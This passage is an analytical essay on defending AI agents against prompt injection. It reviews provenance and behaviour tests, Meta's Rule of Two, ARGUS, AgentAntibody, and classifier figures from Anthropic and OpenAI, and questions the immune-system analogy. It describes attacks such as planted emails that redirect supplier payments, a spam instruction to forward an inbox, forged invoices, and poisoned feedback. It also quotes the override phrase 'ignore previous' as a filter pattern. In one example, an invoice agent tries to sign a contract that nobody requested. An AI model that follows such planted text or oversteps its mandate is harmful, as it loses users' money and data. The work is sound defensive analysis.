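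The researchers concede that their theorem does not prove that an indistinguishable pair exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. If a trusted verifier correctly told the agent whether each action was appropriate, the theorem would no longer apply. In the paper's abstract, however, the researchers make the stronger claim that an attacker can always construct a context in which a blocked action appears legitimate. They do expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents become more autonomous. This is plausible, since such agents would deal with more strangers and consult their users less, but the theorem does not establish it.

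### Why the argument limits both kinds of defence

The theorem covers any defence whose decision depends only on what it observes, including provenance labels. In the bank example, both emails come from the supplier's real account, so both would get the same label even if the record of accounts were perfect. A record of who was typing would distinguish them, but mail servers don't have one.

A behaviour-based defence can't distinguish the two situations either. The proposed payment has the same amount and destination in both, and it serves the user's task equally well. AttriGuard and CausalArmor would also find the same influence from the same text. The situations differ only in who owns the account, and the agent can't determine that from anything it has read or proposed.

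The argument is consistent with the guarantees of FIDES and CaMeL. A defence can set p to zero for every payment that depends on an outsider's account number, so that no planted email can redirect the money. But the agent will then also refuse to pay any supplier that really has changed banks until someone verifies the new account.

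## Defences that use both tests

A defence can test both where an input came from and what it is doing, then combine the results. Raising an alarm only when both tests fire reduces false alarms, while raising one when either fires catches more attacks.

### The arithmetic of two tests

Take the earlier detector, which catches 99% of hostile inputs and flags 1% of harmless ones, and add a second test that is equally good. Suppose again that 1 input in 1,000 is hostile, and that the two tests make their mistakes independently. For 100,000 inputs, 100 of them hostile, the results are:

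| Alarm when | Hostile inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is used alone | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Both tests fire | 98.01 | 9.99 | 91% |
| Either test fires | 99.99 | 1,988 | 5% |

Both tests flag a hostile input with probability 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98 and a harmless one with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Requiring both flags therefore misses about one more attack in 100 than a single test does, but removes 99% of the false alarms, which largely solves the base-rate problem. In Bretscher and Cohn's two-signal model of antibody production, the need for both signals protects the body through the same multiplication.

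Real tests seldom make independent mistakes. A new supplier's first invoice comes from a stranger and leads to an unusual payment, so it could easily set off both tests. If half of the harmless inputs that set off one test also set off the other, the two together would flag about 500 harmless inputs instead of 10, and only 16% of their alarms would be correct.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. If the alarm goes off only when both tests flag an input, an attacker needs to fool just one of them. Someone who can reliably fake a trusted origin cuts the detection rate from 98% to zero, however good the behaviour test is. If either test can set off the alarm, the same attacker must also get past the behaviour test, which catches 99% of ordinary attacks. But the attacker can keep the fake origin and adjust the attack's behaviour until that test misses it too.

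The 99% figure is doubtful against an adaptive attack. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study that tested 12 published defences with attacks refined over many attempts. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Multiplying the original error rates of two of these defences would have given a very misleading estimate of how often an attack would get past both. A pair is more likely to hold up if the two tests use different evidence, such as a label from the mail server and the destination of a payment, than if two language models read the same email.

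### Untrusted text and consequential actions

Many provenance-based defences also test behaviour. FIDES, for example, lets an agent read untrusted mail and make payments, but blocks a payment that the model chose after reading the mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the term "source-sink analysis" for the same idea. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent (the source) and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances (the sink).

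A hijacking that does serious harm through a tool involves both outside influence and a consequential action, so these policies, which look for the combination, should catch it if the labels and the list of actions are right. They don't need to recognise an attack, and requiring both conditions doesn't make them miss attacks the way requiring two imperfect detectors to agree would.

*AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating how mature an agent's safeguards are, proposes a scale based on this distinction. An agent that only marks untrusted text for the model would score at most 1. To score 2, an agent would have to require approval for consequential actions once untrusted content had entered the context, or restrict them to a list fixed beforehand. A score of 3 would require a design in which untrusted content cannot select such actions or supply their details.

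However, harmless work often meets both conditions. Paying an emailed bill is a consequential action based on an outsider's text, so nearly every payment the bill-paying assistant makes would trigger the rule.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an agent's whole design. Until researchers can reliably detect injections, Meta recommends that an agent working on its own have no more than two of these properties in a session:

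- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something outside the conversation or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam with a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox. The developer could restrict input by origin, so that the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. Another option is to restrict behaviour by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients, or by having a person check each draft before the assistant sends it. The remaining option is to run the assistant in a test environment without private data, so that if hijacked it has nothing valuable to send.

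The rule has two exceptions. An agent may have all three properties if a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to validate them. It may also change its configuration during a session. For instance, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The bill-paying assistant needs all three properties, because it reads suppliers' mail, has access to a bank account and sends money. The rule therefore requires somebody to approve its payments, which is a weak safeguard if people approve without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but in a later study Anthropic planted dangerous commands. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default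 Aug 14* (2026), the 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of them, while an automatic classifier caught 89%.

Willison, whose "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication partly inspired the rule, called it the best practical advice available. But he objected to the "safe" label that Meta's diagram gave any two properties, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that "sensitive systems" covers every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without access to them could change things only somewhere like an isolated sandbox. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on the developer's judgement of which systems matter.

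Counting properties within a session can also miss attacks that pass through memory. An assistant could save the false bank details (D) in one session and pay suppliers from its notes in a later session that reads no mail, so each session might appear to have only two properties. The rule works here only if the notes stay labelled as untrusted.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misleading written replies, and that it is poorly suited to some agents, such as those that run in the background with nobody watching.

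### ARGUS

A finer test would let the agent pay a genuine bill and block a fraudulent addition to it. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The request doesn't include the amount or account number, so the agent has to take them from the bill. An attacker has added a note to the bill asking the agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. The payment tool is the right one for the task, and a service charge sounds like part of it.

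ARGUS checks where the support for each decision came from:

1. It starts a graph with the developer's instructions and the user's request, which it treats as benign. It also extracts three limits on the task from the request.
2. Whenever the agent reads something, ARGUS adds it to the graph, linked to the action that fetched it. A language model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. If it is unsure, it traces the graph back to see what supports the passage.
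3. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, ARGUS traces each argument, such as the amount and the payee, to the passages that support it.
4. If any of the support is anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone would justify the same argument.
5. It also checks the whole action against the limits on the task.

The action runs only if it passes. Otherwise the agent gets a hint, such as to verify the payee and try again. In the electricity example, the amount and account on the bill have benign support, but nothing the agent has found supports the service charge. A company policy cited in the note would count as support only if the agent had consulted that policy while doing the user's task and the policy confirmed the charge.

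ARGUS keeps anomalous passages in the agent's context because deleting them made agents complete fewer tasks. It can therefore let an agent use a helpful outside instruction. In one case, it allowed an agent to act on a landlord's notice similar to the supplier's portal notice (A).

The researchers tested ARGUS on AgentLure, their own benchmark of 40 tasks that depend on outside information, each combined with eight kinds of attack. The agent and the defence both used GPT-4o mini. These are some of the results:

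| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

Without an attack, the agent completed only two fewer of the 40 tasks with ARGUS than with no defence. Under attack, it also completed slightly fewer tasks with ARGUS. Even when ARGUS stopped the attack, the agent usually did not finish the user's task, despite the hints.

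Labelling the passages provided most of the protection. The attack success rate rose to 25.0% when the researchers treated everything the agent read as benign, but only to between 7.5% and 11.2% when they removed any of the other three components. A language model decides these labels partly by whether a passage looks out of place, so ARGUS's record of provenance depends on a judgement about content. FIDES would label the whole bill untrusted because of where it came from.

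Weng and colleagues also let the attack writers revise their attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS and a record of why each one had failed. The attack success rate rose to 5.9%. Most of the increase came from messages passed between agents, where the rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0%, because such messages naturally include claims about what somebody has already authorised. The result is encouraging, but the researchers tried each revised attack only once, whereas the automated attack on AttriGuard had hundreds of attempts per case.

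One rewritten attack succeeded by forging the entire invoice. The attacker's account was then the only one the agent could find, and every step from the user's request to the payment was consistent. Weng and colleagues conclude that ARGUS needs to be combined with signed records and checks on the issuer. ARGUS would have the same difficulty with the false bank details (D) if the assistant had no other record of the supplier's account.

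### How AgentAntibody works

Members of the same team designed a system that, unlike the defences so far, learns from its failures. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who asks an agent to handle incoming requests for a financial report. An outsider emails to ask for a copy. Sending it is what the user asked for, but this user also expects, without having said so, to be consulted before internal documents leave the company. Neither the request nor the email contains that rule, so the agent can learn it only from the user's reactions.

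AgentAntibody keeps a library of learned "antibodies", each describing a pattern of unwanted influence and how to respond to it. It handles new outside text in three stages.

In the extraction step, a language model picks out every passage of outside text that could affect the agent's behaviour, including harmless ones. It describes what each passage would make the agent do, how it would bring that about, and how the result would affect the user's task. The paper calls this description an epitope, after the part of an antigen that an immune receptor binds. The description omits names, addresses and amounts, so it can match another attack with different details.

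**Matching.** The system retrieves the antibodies whose summaries are most similar and compares each one with the passage. It scores the three parts of the description from 0 to 1 and calculates

C = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 × G

Each antibody lists conditions that should be present and exclusions that must be absent. G is 0 if any exclusion applies; otherwise it is the share of conditions met. The antibody matches if C reaches its own threshold.

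In the researchers' worked example, an antibody for disclosing internal documents has two conditions: the material is not public and would leave its trusted circle, and the user has not authorised sending it. The outsider's email scores 1.00, 0.75 and 1.00 and meets both conditions, so C = 2.75/3 × 1 ≈ 0.92, which is above the threshold of 0.75. If only one condition held, C would be 0.46 and the antibody would not match. If the user had explicitly approved the disclosure, an exclusion would set C to zero.

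Each antibody specifies its own response, which may be to remove a passage, restrict an action, change the plan or ask the user. In this example, the agent can still find the report and use email for everything else, but it can't send the report to the outsider until the user agrees.

The design uses origin to decide what to examine, since it never extracts passages from the user's own request. It then uses behaviour, and facts such as whether the recipient works for the company, to decide what to stop.

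### How its memory changes

After the agent acts, the user can mark an action as a successful attack or a false alarm. AgentAntibody credits the result to the antibody that affected that action and changes its library accordingly:

| Outcome | Change to the library |
|---|---|
| Successful attack, no antibody matched | Creates a new antibody from the passage responsible |
| Successful attack despite a match | Strengthens the response first, and may widen the pattern or lower the threshold |
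| False alarm | Adds an exclusion, narrows the pattern or raises the threshold |
| Blocked action, no word from the user | Records the event, and may add a condition if it recurs in different incidents |
| Allowed action, no match and no word from the user | Changes nothing |

The caution about blocked actions is sensible. If the system counted every block as a confirmed attack, its mistaken blocks would make it steadily stricter.

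AgentAntibody checks each change in a separate step before saving it. It removes names, account numbers and web addresses from the pattern, then replays the event to see whether the changed antibody now gives the right result. A new antibody must also recognise a paraphrased version of the attack. If the change fails a check, the library stays unchanged.

### LatentBoundaryBench

To test whether a defence can learn unstated rules, the researchers built LatentBoundaryBench, with 200 cases for an office agent and a finance agent. It has four rules, all of which require the user's confirmation:

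- before sending non-public material outside the organisation
- before sending project documents to someone who isn't on the project
- before paying a new payee
- before paying a known payee an unusually large amount

Each of the 160 attack cases pairs a legitimate request with one that breaks a rule, and both use the same tool. The other 40 cases are harmless. The agent can look up facts, such as whether it has paid someone before, but it can't look up the rules.

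With GPT-4o mini, 99.4% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 98.8% against one defended by DRIFT. MELON let through 3.8% of attacks, but the agent completed only 3.5% of legitimate requests. AgentAntibody, which started with an empty library, let through 2.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 99.0% of legitimate requests.

That 2.5% is four attacks out of 160, about as many as we would expect if the system learned each of the four rules from a single failure. This is impressive, but the comparison favours AgentAntibody because it received feedback on its mistakes and the other defences did not. The four rules are also ordinary office policies that a company could write in advance. A fixed rule requiring confirmation for new payees would probably have done as well on those cases. Learning is more valuable for rules that users would not think to state, or that differ between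 users.

The researchers also tested the system on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They scored each attack before the system could learn from it. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80, which means about 4% of the last 75 attacks succeeded. By the end, the library held an average of 2.44 antibodies. Weng and colleagues take this as evidence that the library stores general patterns instead of individual cases. But so few antibodies could hardly have covered the attacks unless many of the attacks were alike.

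The researchers removed one feature at a time to see what it contributed:

| Version | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | LatentBoundaryBench: attacks succeeding | LatentBoundaryBench: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.7% | 42.8% | 2.5% | 99.0% |
| Stores the exact text of attacks | 27.5% | 45.3% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Ends the task after any match | 7.5% | 12.3% | 2.5% | 21.0% |
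| Never revises an antibody | 18.7% | 41.1% | 5.6% | 99.0% |

Remembering exact wording did not help on LatentBoundaryBench. Ending the task after a match stopped at least as many attacks as the full system, so the specific responses mainly improved utility.

### First victims and poisoned feedback

The experiments used small, cheap models for the agents (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash) and GPT-4o mini for the defence. Results varied widely by agent model. On AgentDyn, AgentAntibody cut the attack success rate from 75.0% to 18.8% with Gemini, but only from 4.6% to 2.2% with DeepSeek, which resisted most attacks without the defence. A stronger agent would probably give AgentAntibody fewer failures to learn from and less room to improve.

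The benchmark's scoring program, not users, supplied the feedback. It provided at most ten labels of each kind per agent, all correct and available before the next attack. Real users might not discover a fraudulent payment until the supplier complains weeks later, and some would never report it. Until the mistake is reported, the agent could repeat it many times.

Even with perfect feedback, somebody has to suffer the first attack. That may be acceptable for an unwanted meeting invitation, but not for a large payment. The researchers address this with a "vaccine", a starting library that three volunteers wrote from general security knowledge without seeing the attacks. It reduced the average attack success rate after 80 attacks to 2.0%. With GPT-4o mini on AgentDyn, it also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 53.3% to 42.5%.

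An attacker might also try to corrupt the feedback. Suppose an outsider sends several harmless requests for documents, and the user, tired of confirming them, marks the interruptions as false alarms. AgentAntibody could then add an exclusion that covers a later, harmful request. Its checks ensure that a change fits the user's label, but not that the label is correct. Removing names from the patterns helps an antibody recognise new attackers, but it could also let an exclusion based on one sender's requests apply to another's. The researchers did not test this or any other attack designed with knowledge of AgentAntibody.

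### What the large developers use

Claude Code's auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. A probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but lets the text through. A classifier then checks risky actions and can block them, whether or not the probe has found anything.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the agent's explanations. Like AttriGuard's judge, it doesn't read the outside text. This makes the two layers less likely to fail together, though an attack that gets past the probe and leads to an ordinary-looking action would still succeed. The classifier also has no record of where the details in a tool call came from. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked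 up the job's number or invented it.

Anthropic's classifier blocks an action only if a quick filter and a slower review both flag it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, adding the review cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7%. If 1 action in 1,000 were such an attempt, about 1% of the filter's alarms would be correct, compared with 19% after the review. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. These figures cover the classifier alone, so they don't show how often a hijacking would get past both layers.

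OpenAI relies first on training ChatGPT to refuse planted instructions. A second mechanism, Safe Url, checks whether the agent would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another way. OpenAI argues that filters for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie. It also warns that its link check prevents quiet leaks through web addresses but does not make a page's content trustworthy.

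OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends that companies running their own agents never let untrusted content alone authorise a consequential action. In one example, a code repository contains text instructing a coding agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose code but not put it into use. In another example, which involves no attack, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

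## How far the comparison with immunity holds

Immunology can seem to offer designers of agents some direct advice, by an argument with three premises:

1. Bodies and agents face the same detection problem.
2. Bodies do not rely on foreignness alone.
3. What serves bodies will serve agents.
4. Therefore, agents should watch for damage.

The second premise is well supported. The other two are only partly true, and even if all three were true, the conclusion would not quite follow.

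### Whether the problem is the same

A body and an agent both need large amounts of foreign material, and a few hostile items in it may imitate harmless ones. The material doesn't reliably show where it came from. A protein fragment carries no record of the organism that made it, and language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the models' failure an architectural problem that a better system prompt can't fix.

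However, bodies and agents have different things to protect. Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest (1997), in *Principles of a Computer Immune System*, noted that computer security covers confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability and correctness, whereas an immune system serves only survival. They thought the most important limitation of the analogy was probably that immune systems don't protect secrets. If the email assistant obeys the request to forward the mailbox (B), no file changes, no program crashes, and the assistant works as well as before. All the harm falls on the user, so a detector that checked only the assistant for damage would miss the attack.

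Some viruses use a living cell's machinery without bursting it. A hijacked agent resembles a cell infected this way, and a defender of the comparison could point to that likeness. But killer T cells find such a cell by the viral fragments on its surface, so the example supports detecting what is foreign rather than detecting damage.

### What the second premise supports

Bodies tolerate food and gut bacteria even though these are foreign, and T cells need costimulation as well as a target to activate. But immunologists still dispute what "danger" means, and microbial molecules can set off an immune response without any damage. The comparison therefore supports using some evidence besides an input's origin to detect hijacking, and damage is only one candidate.

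*Conceptual Frameworks for Artificial Immune Systems* (Stepney, Smith and colleagues, 2005) describes recognising a potentially harmful invader as necessary but not sufficient for an immune response. "Necessary" is too strong, because in autoimmune disease the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. But if the description is roughly right, the body is a better model for combining the tests of origin and behaviour than for replacing one with the other. FIDES combines them by blocking a payment only if the model chose it after reading untrusted text.

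### Whether biological designs transfer

Natural selection favors designs that work well enough to improve survival, but they need not be perfect or minimal. Forrest and Hofmeyr (2001), in *Engineering an Immune System*, add that lower animals seem to do fine with simpler immune systems. An engineer who copies the human immune system may copy complexity that an agent doesn't need.

In *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?*, Banu (2026) tested the third premise more directly, using simulations to compare agent designs based on biology with simple alternatives. None of the three main designs detects planted text, but the results are relevant to whether biology is worth copying at all.

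One design imitates the way bacteria sense how many of them are present. Each simulated agent has a suspicion score, which averages 0.15 if the agent is sound and 0.80 if it is compromised. The agents add their scores to a shared signal that fades over time, and a strong enough signal raises the alarm. These are the results for 20 agents, with eight of them compromised in the detection test and none in the false alarm test:

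| Alarm when | Time steps with compromise detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent scores above 0.5 | 100% | About 18% |
| At least half score above 0.5 | 0.5% | 0% |
| The shared signal is strong enough | 86.6% | 0% |

Banu counts this as a success for the biological design. But a vote that needs ten agents will nearly always fail when only eight are compromised. A vote that needed four would be just as simple. In this simulation, a sound agent scores above 0.5 about 0.98% of the time, so the chance that four of 20 sound agents do so at once is

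C(20, 4) × 0.0098^4 × 0.9902^16 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 25,000. (Larger numbers of agents add almost nothing to this.) A compromised agent scores above 0.5 about 98% of the time, so at least four of the eight would do so in practically every time step. The plain vote would detect more than the bacterial method and raise almost no false alarms.

The second design rations an agent's budget the way a cell rations energy. Under bursts of demand, it served every critical operation, while a simple counter served 39.8% of them. This comparison was also uneven, because the counter couldn't prioritise critical operations and only the biological versions had their budgets topped up during the run. Removing the most elaborate part of the design didn't change the share of critical operations served.

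The remaining design detects stuck agents by combining how repetitive their messages are with how uncertain the model is. When agents were repeating themselves because they were close to an answer, it left them alone 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a test of repetition alone. On exact loops, the simpler test did better, by 94% to 57%. Both results depend on a good measure of similarity in meaning. With a measure that didn't capture meaning, the simpler test did better in every case.

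Banu concludes that biological designs are worth their complexity when they enforce a fixed rule, not when they are meant to make cleverer judgements. If so, agents would gain more from labels that software enforces than from a detector that estimates danger, which is nearly the opposite of the advice the argument began with.

### Labels

Software can attach a label that an attacker cannot write, and cells have nothing like it. Banu (2026) proves in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* that if software labels messages by the channel they arrived through, two messages from the same channel get the same label whatever they contain. An email that claims to be a system message is therefore still labelled as an email.

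The best reply is that bodies also make some use of how a substance enters. For example, guinea pigs that had eaten picryl chloride tolerated it on their skin. Source labels can also mislead when an attacker writes through a trusted channel, a case that the proof excludes. Banu's default settings rank tool output above the user's own messages, so the fake error reports on Sentry could have received the highest trust. Developers could fix that by recording who wrote each report, but T cells have no such record to improve.

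### Losses

A body can often wait until some damage has occurred before responding, because it replaces lost cells. Somayaji and colleagues listed this disposability among the principles that computers might copy, but warned that a network built on it would need largely interchangeable machines. Payments are not interchangeable. If an assistant pays a fraudulent invoice for $88,000 and the supplier's complaint reveals the fraud a month later, the money may already be gone.

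Developers can make some actions easier to reverse, for example by having an assistant hold payments overnight, move deleted files to a recycle bin or edit a copy of a document. The body can suffer permanent damage too, such as heart damage from rheumatic fever. The difference is therefore smaller than it first appears. But a delay helps only if new evidence arrives in time, and a leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the mailbox.

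### Many copies of one model

Immune systems vary from person to person, so a microbe that evades one may not evade another. But many agents run the same model. An attacker can rent that model, revise an email until it hijacks the model, and send it to 10,000 users. If all the users' agents shared the weakness, the email might hijack nearly all of them, whereas it would hijack about 100 if their defences were all different and it got past 1% of them.

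Agents that share a model still differ in their tools, instructions and memories, which gives them some protection. Sharing a model also helps defenders. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes "vaccines" for agents. One kind adjusts a model's internal activations to steer it away from harmful reasoning. Developers could compute the adjustment once and reuse it on every agent with that model, whereas doctors have to vaccinate people one at a time. This helps considerably if the vaccine arrives before the attack has spread. An attacker might distribute a malicious vaccine, so the proposal requires agents to check a vaccine's signature before loading it.

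### Meaning and context

A receptor binds a molecule because their shapes fit, but a sentence has no comparable property that makes it harmful. "Delete the old copies" is helpful in a colleague's note about a folder the user wants tidied, but harmful if the old copies are the only backups.

An immune cell's response to an antigen depends on context as well as binding. Newborn mice became tolerant of a foreign antigen or attacked it depending on the dose and on which cells presented it. Biologists can identify and measure the molecules that carry much of this context, such as those that supply costimulation, but nobody could list all the facts that might change what a sentence means for a particular user.

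Attackers can also reword a sentence to get past a defence. Pathogens adapt too, and Banu lists several of their methods, including gradual changes to the molecules that immune cells recognise. He recommends that defenders keep updating their records of attack patterns and normal behaviour, and use several different filters and models. Mixing defences is sound advice, but updating the record of normal behaviour is riskier, because the behaviour of an attacker who acts slowly enough could become part of it, as could happen with LISYS.

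### What recent papers borrow

The three recent proposals that draw most broadly on immunology all build on self and nonself, and none relies on Matzinger's danger model. (AgentAntibody, by Weng and colleagues, mainly borrows the immune system's ability to learn from each encounter.)

Shen and colleagues define security as defence against nonself and health as the preservation of self, and arrange their defences in six layers. Before the system adopts a vaccine, it tests the vaccine on a collection of harmless behaviours and calculates an "autoimmunity rate":

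AIR = harmless behaviours blocked / harmless behaviours tested

The system rejects the vaccine if this rate, which is a false alarm rate, reaches a limit typically set between 1% and 5%. Setting a limit in advance is good practice, but 5% is high. At that rate, an assistant that took 200 harmless actions a day would have ten of them blocked. If 1 action in 1,000 were hostile and the vaccine caught 99% of those, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

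The collection of harmless behaviours also grows with the agent's own history. If a hijacking went unnoticed and entered the collection, the system would mark down any vaccine that blocked it. Shen and colleagues present a conceptual design and have not yet measured the autoimmunity rate in large experiments.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* uses "self" in two ways. Its provenance labels separate self from nonself by the channel a message came through. In its monitor, self is an agent's usual behaviour, including its response times, vocabulary and error rate, so nonself means unfamiliar. The monitor flags an agent only if its behaviour is unusual and there is a second signal, which Banu models on costimulation. The second signal can be a failed test that the system planted, confirmation from another check, a repeated anomaly or a flag from a human operator, none of which measures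 damage.

Banu tested this monitor in a simulation, where it detected every compromised agent and raised false alarms on 0.4% of the others. In a version based on attacks from AgentDojo, it again detected every compromised agent, with no false alarms. But the simulation represented an attack by shifting the numbers that described an agent's behaviour, and no language model processed the attack. The results confirm that the program works as designed, but they are weak evidence that it would catch a real hijacking. Banu describes injection detection in his companion experiments as "precise but low-recall", meaning that it raises few false alarms but misses many attacks.

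In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) write about alignment (making models conform to human preferences), not hijacking. They report no measurements and acknowledge that analogies like the one with immunity have inherent limitations. They use the distinction between self and nonself as a model for detecting anomalies, and negative selection as a model for toning down detectors that raise too many false alarms. They discuss damage mainly as something to repair after an immune response.

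Their most useful recommendation is to check a model with different methods from those used to align it. They compare using the same methods to a cleaner and a health inspector who rely on the same ceiling light, so both miss the insects under the sofa. Similarly, two defences against hijacking can miss the same attacks if they rely on the same methods. The recommendation is good, but it doesn't depend on the comparison with immunity.

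### Earlier doubts about the analogy

Somayaji and colleagues, who built artificial immune systems, wrote in 1997 that they were ultimately not interested in imitating biology. They warned that imitation could lead engineers to overlook better non-biological solutions, or to adopt assumptions that suit a body but not a computer. Engineers who imitate immunity could overlook integrity labels, for example, because Denning and Biba developed their methods without drawing on immunology.

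Stepney and colleagues objected to "reasoning by metaphor", in which designers go straight from a simple picture of biology to an algorithm. They proposed that researchers first observe the biological system, build and test a model of it, and turn the model into a computational framework they can analyse, and only then design algorithms. They also warned about algorithms based on Niels Jerne's immune network theory, which immunologists did not widely accept. An algorithm based on incorrect biology may still work, but its designers need another explanation of why it does. The same caution applies to anything built on the danger model.

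Shen and colleagues mostly match parts of the immune system to parts of a software defence, such as skin to input filters and sandboxes, and memory cells to a network for sharing vaccines. They nevertheless insist that the result is more than a metaphor. Banu adds proofs and simulations, but these mainly concern the software and don't test the biological models behind it.

The new designs do draw on more of biology than earlier ones. In *Towards a conceptual framework for innate immunity*, Twycross and Aickelin (2005) observed that artificial immune systems had mostly copied adaptive immunity, the part that learns during an individual's life. Shen's and Banu's designs both include an innate layer of fixed rules. One of Banu's filters looks for phrases such as "ignore previous", much as old virus scanners looked for patterns copied from known viruses.

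In *Application areas of AIS*, Hart and Timmis (2008) reviewed a decade of work on artificial immune systems and asked whether it had been worthwhile. They found many successes but few outstanding solutions to hard practical problems. By comparison, one 2004 conference on evolutionary algorithms, which they conceded was an older field, included 38 papers on real-world applications. They argued that an immune algorithm had to achieve something no other method could, and that beating other algorithms on benchmarks was not enough.

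That standard is too strict for a defence against hijacking, though it makes sense for judging whether a field should exist. A user benefits from any defence that stops more attacks or blocks less legitimate work, even if another method could eventually do the same. The defence still has to beat a good simple alternative, and the four-agent vote suggests that Banu's alternatives were sometimes too weak to show that it does.
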